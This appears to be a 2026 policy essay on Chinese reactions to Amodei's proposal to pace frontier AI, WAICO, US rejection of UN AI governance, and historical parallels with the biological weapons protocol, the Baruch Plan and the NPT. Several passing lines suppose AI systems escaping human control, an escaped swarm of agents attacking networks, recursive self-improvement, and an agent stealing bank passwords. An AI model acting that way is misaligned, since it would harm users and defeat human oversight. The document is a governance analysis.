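Chinese readers could find fairer accounts of the plan. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the nationalist news site Guancha (观察者网), mocks Americans for bringing China into every argument about AI, but it reports all three steps and Amodei's insistence on verification. It also quotes the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning objecting to smears against China, though she was not replying to Amodei's essay, since she spoke on September 11, the day before it appeared.

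Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times, believed that Amodei sincerely wanted to reduce the risks of AI. He mentioned acquaintances who run the AI agent OpenClaw only on a separate computer, for fear that it will steal their bank passwords. But he thought Amodei also had a second goal. In the title of his commentary, *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (胡, 2026), Hu accused him of turning the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. He added that Amodei was quite open about this. Hu's reading fits Amodei's essay better than the Global Times editorial does, because it does not treat the safety concern as a disguise.

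The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, according to AP. The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, so an intelligence chief may have been thinking of espionage and political unrest as well as AI systems escaping human control.

The most personal response came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations efficiently on chips. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of Liu's September 13 blog post, which spread widely. Liu expected AI to match his own work within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, a view very close to Amodei's account of the race. But he feared that a few companies would keep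 the best AI for themselves. Letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI, he wrote, would be as grave as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He proposed giving everyone powerful models cheaply and openly.

Liu's accusation is a version of the charge that safety proposals freeze a lead, though he aims it at a company more than a country. Chinese media outlets, one of them state-owned, covered him sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

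Zhang thinks many Chinese analysts misjudge Amodei because they look for his motives in company accounts and opinion polls. She once told a well-travelled Chinese contact that Amodei believes democracies must lead in a technology that could multiply national power. The contact could hardly believe that this was Amodei's whole motive. If Zhang is right, some of the commercial explanations in the Chinese press were honest mistakes. But correcting them would not make the plan more acceptable to Beijing, because Amodei sincerely believes that China must not win.

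### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24 and 25, less than two weeks after the editorial. The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two governments also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

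Such a channel would let Washington warn Beijing if an escaped swarm of AI agents began attacking Chinese networks, so that Beijing would not mistake an accident for an American attack. It would need no inspectors, and each government would share information about its chips or weights only if it chose to. None of the five charges applies easily to it, which may be one reason both sides could accept it.

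China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, described the outcome warmly in an interview with *Newsweek*. According to the Washington Examiner's *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he said the first round of the dialogue had taken place during Xi's visit and the next would follow in November. He wanted the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", a phrase that would also fit Amodei's proposal.

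Xie also told Washington not to draw an "iron curtain" around AI, repeating the charge of exclusion in Cold War language. As evidence that openness is safe, he pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open-weight model to help stop the July attack. This shows that open models can help defenders, but it does not support his broader claim that openness creates no insecurity, because attackers can download the same models.

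Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this commitment.

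### Amodei's second essay

Amodei (2026) returned to the subject the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed American legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats the legislative proposals and the company's voluntary measures as separate parts of the essay. The distinction matters for Ma's prediction because admitting evaluators, though a real commitment, does not show that a company has slowed down.

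Amodei softened his language on China more than his position. He now described the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and in a footnote he applauded the incident channel. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing power had tightened one of the restrictions he had asked for. There is no evidence that his essay prompted the rule, but the timing was unlikely to reassure anyone who had believed the Global Times editorial.

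### Effects of the hostile coverage

The Straits Times published *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter from a freelance policy adviser, on the day the summit opened. The adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". The last two labels are inexact. Amodei applied "grave danger" to a Chinese lead in AI, and the existential threat he described was what might follow if someone broke an agreement. Chinese officials did negotiate with the American government, though on subjects narrower than pacing.

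The hostile coverage did not prevent the dialogue, the incident channel or the November talks. Before the editorial appeared, both governments had already planned to discuss AI, and Beijing could let a newspaper attack Amodei while its diplomats kept their language mild.

There is also no good evidence that the coverage defeated a joint slowdown. By December the two governments had not announced common tests, a speed limit or even the ban on dangerous uses that Amodei thought easiest. But Trump had opposed slowing down from the start, so Beijing never received an American pacing proposal to refuse. Some Western critics attacked the plan for the opposite reason. Leavy (2026), for example, headlined his article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

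The coverage may have done more damage among the engineers whose help any testing or verification inside Chinese companies would require. Zhang found the comments on Liu's post overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". She warns that the Chinese technologists who know American AI researchers best are beginning to see only anti-Chinese ideology in the Americans' work. But online comments are a poor sample of opinion, and Liu published his post on the same day as the Global Times editorial. Amodei's own words, which Chinese technologists could read for themselves, probably angered them as much as the state press did.

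## Washington's suspicion of Chinese and UN proposals

The US government had already rejected most global AI governance for itself by the time Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to shut China out of it. American officials said that international bodies would use safety rules to take control of AI, and that caution would give China the lead. They mainly criticised the United Nations, which Beijing wants to have a central role. Beijing has also founded its own AI organisation.

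### China's initiative, action plan and organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after Washington widened its chip controls. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes proposals that governments test AI according to its level of risk, keep it under human control, and work together against misuse by terrorists and criminals.

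Other clauses concern power. Beijing opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, and it sees the American chip controls as such measures. It wanted developers to share their knowledge and release AI as open source. Companies selling AI abroad would have to obey local laws, so an American chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules. Beijing also supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI.

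A 13-point action plan followed in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good". The non-binding plan covers computing infrastructure, data, technical standards, help for developing countries, and joint work on testing and threat information. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on the same day.

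Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on July 16, 2026. They included a dozen from Asia and ten from Africa, as well as Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he said that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

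According to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who went through the agreement article by article, WAICO will deal only with civilian AI. It is supposed to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train officials and engineers, encourage open-source development, and align members' rules and technical standards. None of the functions he lists would let it inspect a company, license a model or punish a member.

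WAICO's Council will decide by consensus where it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so in an organisation of 38, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a vote. China would have no veto, but it would host the headquarters in Shanghai. Governments, companies and individuals may give money if the Council approves, so Chinese AI companies could help fund the body that coordinates standards for their products.

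The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that with three members a single vote could settle a decision, although under the two-thirds rule this could happen only if the other two stayed away or abstained.

More countries signed on July 31, among them Iran, Vietnam and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify on November 6, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) records. Three days later, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported in Chinese. WAICO still needed two more ratifications, and Guo described it as an organisation in preparation.

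### "Centralized control" at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI brings together experts to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments and others compare policies.

On September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology chief, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). According to a machine transcript of the speech (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025), he argued that too much regulation encourages centralisation and makes AI more likely to serve "tyranny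 and conquest". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said stand in the way of progress.

Kratsios did not name China in the speech, but the administration's AI Action Plan had been more direct two months earlier. It said that many international bodies promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

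According to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, replied that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN would only provide platforms for cooperation. A month later, the United States had not changed its position. Its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the scientific panel's 40 members.

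The same month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said that the administration had rejected global governance of AI "many times", Common Dreams reported. He accused the Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He added that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries", according to New India Abroad. Kratsios was describing safety policy as a way to preserve a lead, in his version for bureaucrats and large companies. Chinese critics of Amodei would later say much the same about Anthropic.

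Washington had already dismissed the Global Dialogue by the time it held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, used the meeting to promote the 2023 initiative and to present China as a pioneer in helping other countries build AI skills, according to Chen.

This hostility was fairly new. The Stimson Center noted that Kratsios's remarks differed in tone from earlier American statements. In March 2024 the Biden administration had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China sponsored another on capacity building that July. The assembly adopted both without a vote. The later rejection reflects one administration's views, so it is a poor guide to future administrations' views on international rules.

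### Trump on slowing down and on working with China

President Trump's objection has more to do with the race against China than with bureaucracy. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that "very negative forces" were predicting AI disasters that would not happen. He said that the United States was leading China and that whoever won the AI race "wins", but he accepted that "guardrails" were needed. Chen takes these remarks from a Reuters report.

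Trump met Xi later that month, and the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue. But by October 2 Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November, after meeting Xi again, he said some joint guardrails were needed after all.

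These statements are hard to fully reconcile. They fit best with a president who will discuss AI with Xi directly but does not want any agreement that limits how fast American companies move. In a bilateral dialogue, Washington can choose what to disclose and can walk away at any time, whereas a UN process continues without it. Axios (2025) pointed out that by staying outside, the United States might not be part of a global agreement on how to respond if an AI disaster occurs.

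### How far the suspicion is warranted

The charge of "centralized control" was false of the two UN bodies as they stood, since the panel writes assessments and the dialogue hosts discussions. Magliveras, who is scathing about the UN, complains that neither can lead to binding law. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States has a veto there. A narrower and more reasonable worry, which Kratsios did not raise, is that voluntary standards become mandatory in practice over time, because governments copy them into procurement rules and companies then have to comply to sell.

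The charges of espionage and remote control hardly apply to WAICO, which has no inspectors and would not operate anyone's equipment. An American official could still worry about where data go when a member country rents AI services from a Chinese company, but that risk would exist without WAICO.

China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so its proposals would shrink the American lead rather than freeze it. If every country adopted China's 2023 initiative in full, Washington would have to end its chip controls, and American developers would be expected to share their methods. American officials are right that the initiative serves China's interests. It may also serve the interests of a country such as Laos, which has no prospect of leading in AI and would like cheap access to it.

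Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, sees WAICO as seeking to lead global standards and infrastructure. Washington has the same ambition. Kratsios told the Security Council he wanted American AI to be the "global gold standard". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an American executive order of July 2025 promotes the worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models to preserve American dominance. An official who defends that order can't easily object to WAICO merely for promoting Chinese standards.

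WAICO's rules formally apply to all members equally. They cover only civilian AI, which exempts every member's armed forces, including China's, and leaves out the military uses that most worry American strategists. The 2023 initiative's clause on obeying local law also applies to everyone, but it benefits a government that censors chatbots more than one that does not.

Any state may apply to join WAICO, so the United States is outside by choice, but the founding members would write the first standards and states that joined later would inherit them. China could have objected on the same grounds to the network of safety institutes that Washington launched in San Francisco. Beijing also placed WAICO outside the UN system, although in 2023 it had supported talks within the UN on creating an institution. Magliveras cites A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, who suggests that China will use WAICO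 to influence discussions at the UN. If so, American officials have some reason to connect WAICO with those discussions.

There is decent evidence that Kratsios believes what he says about regulation. His party has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI, which has nothing to do with China or the UN. But the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, imposed stronger central control than anything the UN had proposed. The administration as a whole seems to object mainly to control by others.

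### Russia and India speak for themselves

At the September 2025 meeting, Russia's representative agreed with China about Western dominance but not about the Security Council's role in AI governance. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called that role "indispensable". Russia's representative said discussing AI there was "at the very least premature", because Western states were overrepresented and might impose rules that preserved their technological leadership. Russia, like the United States, has a veto in the council, so it had little to fear from a binding resolution. It may have been more concerned that Western governments would use the meetings to gain UN endorsement for their own standards.

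He also dismissed the international AI meetings at Bletchley in 2023 and Paris in 2025 as "non-inclusive", although China signed both declarations and India co-chaired the Paris meeting. In the interpreter's English, he called the emerging regulatory system "dangerous and harmful" because it divided uses of AI into good and bad, and he asked who would decide which was which. His complaint about exclusion from rule-making has some force where a small group invites the others. It is less convincing as an argument against judging uses at all, since Russia itself wanted UN disarmament bodies to set rules for military AI, and they would have to make the same distinctions.

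Russia welcomed the UN panel and dialogue, on condition that states took the leading role and developers obeyed national laws. It also joined WAICO, along with five other members of the RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states. But Russia had its own reasons for concern about sovereignty. President Vladimir Putin had warned in 2023 that a foreign monopoly in AI would be dangerous for Russia, a warning that would also apply to a Chinese monopoly.

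India's language was milder. Sibi George, a senior Indian diplomat, recalled Prime Minister Narendra Modi's call for governance and standards that "uphold our shared values, address risks, and build trust" (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). He added that the standards should promote innovation, reflect countries' dependence on one another and make the benefits of AI widely accessible. In December 2025 India's UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, welcomed a UN plan for a network to build AI skills (Parvathaneni, 2025, *Briefing on "Towards a Network for Inclusive AI Capacity Development"*), the kind of UN work that Washington was rejecting.

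India cares about sovereignty too. At the New Delhi summit, Modi named national sovereignty as one of five principles for AI and said that people had a right to their own data. India also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with China and Russia. The organisation's leaders called for coordinating AI rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", as translated in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. However, China's announcements of the WAICO signings do not mention India, though they name only some of the signatories. India, which refused the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, has its own reasons to dislike rules written by others, whether in Washington or Beijing.

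The language of colonialism at the Security Council came from African leaders. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control a community's technology and data. Algeria's foreign minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing AI, especially military AI. Neither accused a particular country, and their warnings would apply to Chinese suppliers as well as American ones.

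### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

Long before AI became a subject of diplomacy, the United States had rejected an international safety regime for fear of exposing its secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 a group of member states began negotiating a protocol to add verification, and by spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 210 pages.

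The draft protocol had three main parts:

- Declarations: governments would list their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain other sites, such as vaccine plants, that could be turned to weapons work.
- Visits: a new international organisation would send small teams to declared sites, some of them chosen at random, to check that the declarations were accurate. Teams could also visit to clear up a doubtful declaration.
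- Investigations: a member that suspected a violation could ask for an inspection of a particular facility, which would go ahead if a majority of the organisation's executive council agreed.

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the group that Washington could not support the draft and that redrafting would not fix it. He said the draft would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

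He argued that a biodefence laboratory developing vaccines and detectors has to study how an attack might work, and that an inspector who learned which germs it was preparing for could work out which ones it was not. The argument about trade secrets concerned the drug and biotechnology industry, in which American companies led the world. An inspector might recognise a valuable microbe strain or fermentation method from the equipment or a stray sample. American officials also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls on biological equipment, which several developing countries wanted to loosen.

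Mahley also argued that the visits would not catch cheats, because a weapons maker needs only a small room and ordinary equipment and can clean up before a team arrives. Inspections could miss weapons and still be used to steal secrets, because a cheat hides the evidence while an honest company has its secrets on the premises.

Supporters of the protocol, including European governments and arms control specialists in the United States, replied that the draft already dealt with the problem. Under a system called managed access, the host could cover equipment, switch off screens and keep visitors out of sensitive rooms, provided it tried to answer their questions in some other way. During the random visits, the host would decide how much access to give. Chemical companies had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and practice visits to biological sites suggested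 that staff could protect commercial secrets. The supporters thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and give governments a way to pursue their suspicions, though they did not claim that inspectors would find every hidden laboratory. They pointed out that American negotiators had themselves asked for some of the limits that weakened the visits.

Six weeks later the *New York Times* revealed some of the biodefence secrets. American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat existing vaccines. Officials called the work defensive, but some experts doubted that the convention allowed all of it. The report strengthened both sides of the argument, because it showed that the United States had sensitive defensive work to protect and that inspections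 might have exposed activities it would have struggled to justify.

The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft, although China, Iran and others had also disputed parts of it, and the convention still has no inspectors. The United States was a democracy with a free press, and it had more to lose from visits than most countries because its biotechnology industry led the world and had more worth copying. Its fears closely resemble the espionage charge that Chinese officials and state media made about chip tracking, though Mahley did not accuse the protocol's drafters of seeking domination.

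At the General Assembly on September 23, 2025, Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the same convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. At the Security Council the next day, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

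## Nuclear rules written by nuclear powers: the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States rejected a biological weapons protocol that came out of a UN-style negotiation, but it wrote rules for nuclear weapons itself. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. In 1968, it joined the Soviet Union in presenting a treaty that would stop other countries from getting the bomb but set no date for either of them to give it up. Opponents of both proposals said that the countries proposing them wanted to keep a monopoly.

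### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 proposal grew out of the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946), which a State Department committee and its scientific advisers completed in March. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch added tougher terms on punishment. The text of his speech of June 14, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), sets out a system that works roughly as follows:

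1. Governments create an International Atomic Development Authority and define its powers in a charter.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of the supply.
3. It owns or manages every activity that could threaten world security, above all the plants that make bomb material, and spreads those plants around the world. Only the authority may do research on atomic explosives. Safer work, such as running a research reactor, needs its licence.
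4. Its inspectors have free access to look for secret mines and plants. Their job is easier than it sounds, because nobody else may lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any such plant is a warning in itself.
5. Violators face penalties fixed in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto them.
6. Once the controls are working, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and gives the authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

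Baruch opposed the veto because, he said, a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within a year, leaving little time for debate. He left the timing of the stages to later negotiation, and his offer was subject to American "constitutional processes", so the Senate could reject it.

### Gromyko's reversal of the order

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed starting with disarmament, the last step in Baruch's plan. Under his draft convention, countries would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. According to a secret cable that the Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening, he also wanted two committees, one to discuss the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods, and the other to work on policing and sanctions. Canada,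 Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported Baruch's approach at the same meeting.

| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control of uranium and dangerous plants | A ban on making, keeping and using the bomb |
| American bombs | Given up after controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Inspection of Soviet territory | Begins while America still has its bombs | Left to a committee |
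| If the deal collapses halfway | America has bombs and a map of Soviet uranium | America has no bombs and cannot tell whether the Soviet Union is making any |

The order of steps each side proposed put most of the risk on the other. Gromyko's ban would have applied to every country equally, but only the United States had bombs to destroy.

Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet draft "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram of June 26, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (Smith, 1946). He said it hid the real issue, which was inspection. He advised Washington to offer talks on controlling all weapons, provided that inspectors could move freely through military sites. If Moscow refused, he wrote, "Soviet pretensions will have been exposed". Smith insisted that the offer be sincere, but he was plainly also thinking about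 how it would look.

Gromyko gave Smith some support on July 31 when he told a private UN meeting that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. For decades afterward, Soviet leaders objected to foreign inspectors on their soil, most famously after 1955.

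### What Soviet officials and newspapers said

Smith reported that on June 21 the Soviet press quoted most of Gromyko's speech, although it had not yet told readers what Baruch proposed. On July 1 the US Navy exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and Pravda commented that the test had undermined belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. In August the Moscow embassy told the U.S. State Department (1946) that the party journal *Bolshevik* had published an editorial accusing "reactionaries" of using American and British policy to carry out "plans of world domination". The embassy thought the editorial was meant to end any hope among party members of friendship with the West.

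Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov made the accusation against the plan itself in his October 29 speech to the General Assembly, published as *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Molotov, 1946). He said the plan suffered from "a certain amount of egoism" and that its control was international only in appearance and protected, "in a veiled form, the monopolistic position of the United States". He added that the monopoly would not last because scientists could not be "shut up in a box". He also defended the veto, arguing that without it a group of states led by the strongest power would dominate whoever was in the minority.

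A later official Soviet history, hosted by the Marxists Internet Archive, adds the charge of espionage. It says Washington would have controlled atomic production in the Soviet Union and collected military intelligence wherever countries made bomb material.

The charge of monopoly was partly true. Baruch's plan would have left no country with a bomb if every stage had gone ahead, but the United States would have kept its monopoly throughout the dangerous transition and had a large say in when the transition ended. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made much the same complaint from inside Truman's cabinet. In a letter to Truman that became public in September 1946, he objected that other countries would have to stop military research and disclose their uranium while Americans withheld their own knowledge until they were satisfied. Truman demanded his resignation two days after the letter appeared.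 According to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch called Wallace's account "misinformation or complete distortion", and Wallace replied that Baruch's inflexibility had "created the impasse".

The charge of espionage was accurate about what inspectors would have learned. In 1946 the Soviet Union was a closed country, and American planners lacked good maps of much of it. Teams searching for hidden uranium mines would have seen railways, factories and bases. But no one could have checked a ban on atomic weapons without such searches, so the fact that they would have exposed these sites does not show that Baruch wanted them for spying.

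Molotov's fear of being outvoted was realistic. On December 30, 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The argument over that veto continued into 1947. Gromyko told the Security Council in February that dropping it would "sow seeds of suspicion" among the great powers. He also accused some people of using continued bomb production to apply political pressure (UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He agreed that violators should be punished, and that the control body could make some of its decisions by majority. Colombia's delegate, Eduardo Zuleta Ángel, replied eleven days later. If an accused great power could veto its own punishment, he said, the system would work only against the countries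 least likely to build a bomb. He also thought it unjust to ask Americans to destroy their weapons before controls existed (UN Security Council's *Hundred and twelfth meeting*, 1947).

Zuleta Ángel's logic was right, but the veto mattered less in practice than either side implied, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a world war however the Security Council voted. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original report, later wrote that Baruch's language about punishment added nothing useful to a treaty and was almost certain to make the Russians refuse it.

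### Whether any terms could have satisfied Stalin

In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on December 25, 1946, five days before the UN vote, and tested a bomb in August 1949. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, finds that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to their position at the UN but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. He cites Gromyko, who was sure forty years later that Stalin would never have abandoned his bomb project. Gromyko thought Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his bombs either.

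The Soviet documents that Holloway discusses also show how Moscow responded to criticism. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved Molotov's proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. The proposal seems more likely to have been a better way of refusing than a real concession, because the inspectors would have worked in a system where Moscow kept its veto, and the Soviet bomb programme never slowed.

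Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, had proposed an alternative in September 1945. He wanted Truman to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. He warned that talking to the Russians with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase their distrust. Truman did not try this. Stalin's response can't be known for certain, but Soviet evidence suggests he would have taken the concession and kept building his own bomb.

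The accusation of domination may still have been sincere. In September 1946 the Soviet ambassador in Washington privately warned his own government that the Truman administration was determined to dominate the world (Novikov, 1946, *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*). Novikov later recalled that Molotov had guided what he wrote, so he may have been telling his minister what the minister wanted to read. Even so, Stalin could have believed the warning, and that belief would have given him a reason to want a bomb whatever Baruch offered.

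### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear bombs, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep more countries from getting them. On January 18, 1968, the two governments jointly gave a complete draft treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. President Johnson said it had an "agreed safeguards article" and other changes that would make it "widely acceptable" (Johnson, 1968, *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*). The signing ceremony took place on July 1.

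The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) classifies members that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, as nuclear-weapon states and all other members as non-nuclear-weapon states.

- The five nuclear-weapon states may keep their bombs but must not give them to anyone or help non-nuclear countries to make them. They promise, along with everyone else, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.
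- The non-nuclear states must not make or acquire bombs, and must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Safeguards are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting the material to weapons.
- All members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

The treaty also gave the nuclear-weapon states a veto of the kind Baruch had wanted to abolish, because any amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that has joined.

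### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India had pressed for a different bargain, in which the existing nuclear powers would stop adding to their arsenals at the same time as everyone else renounced the bomb. In 1965 it was one of eight non-aligned countries behind a General Assembly resolution that called for an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In 1967 its negotiator in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said that countries without the bomb could tolerate apartheid in weapons but not in peaceful technology. India refused to sign the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. A few months after those tests Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that if deterrence kept the great powers safe, it should work for India too.

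The treaty's cutoff date also worsened India's security problem with China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. The treaty would recognise China's arsenal and forbid India to build its own.

The treaty's rules are unequal, as critics complain, and nobody disputes that two governments did most of the drafting. Defenders reply that apartheid sorted people by race and gave them no choice, whereas countries join the NPT voluntarily and can leave with three months' notice. Some, however, joined under heavy pressure from an ally. Defenders also argue that a country that gives up the bomb is safer if its neighbours have done the same and inspectors are checking. And since the five nuclear powers were not going to disarm in 1968, equality would probably have meant many more countries with bombs.

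India's defenders can answer that the disarmament promise has no deadline. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads, and it still contains roughly 12,000. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, which removed one of their few chances to demand more.

South Africa's position in this dispute is unusual because its apartheid government secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear state.

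India's later conduct suggests that it objected to its own place in the system at least as much as to the system itself. In 2008, after a deal with Washington, the countries that export nuclear technology made an exception for India. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspectors and chose which ones. It kept its bombs and has still not joined the NPT. The arrangement gave India in practice many of the privileges it had called apartheid, though accepting them did not make its description of the treaty less accurate.

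### Industrial secrets in West Germany and Japan

The treaty also alarmed two American allies. West German politicians described it as a form of domination, in language similar to that of the Soviet press. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, compared it to a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions", and the former chancellor Konrad Adenauer called it the Morgenthau Plan squared, after a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

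Part of their objection was strategic, since some of these politicians wanted to keep open the option of a European nuclear force. Another part was commercial, since West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries that would compete with American ones. Inspectors would enter West German and Japanese plants but not those of their American, Soviet and British rivals.

To see why that worried engineers, consider how safeguards work. An inspector checks a plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

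unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

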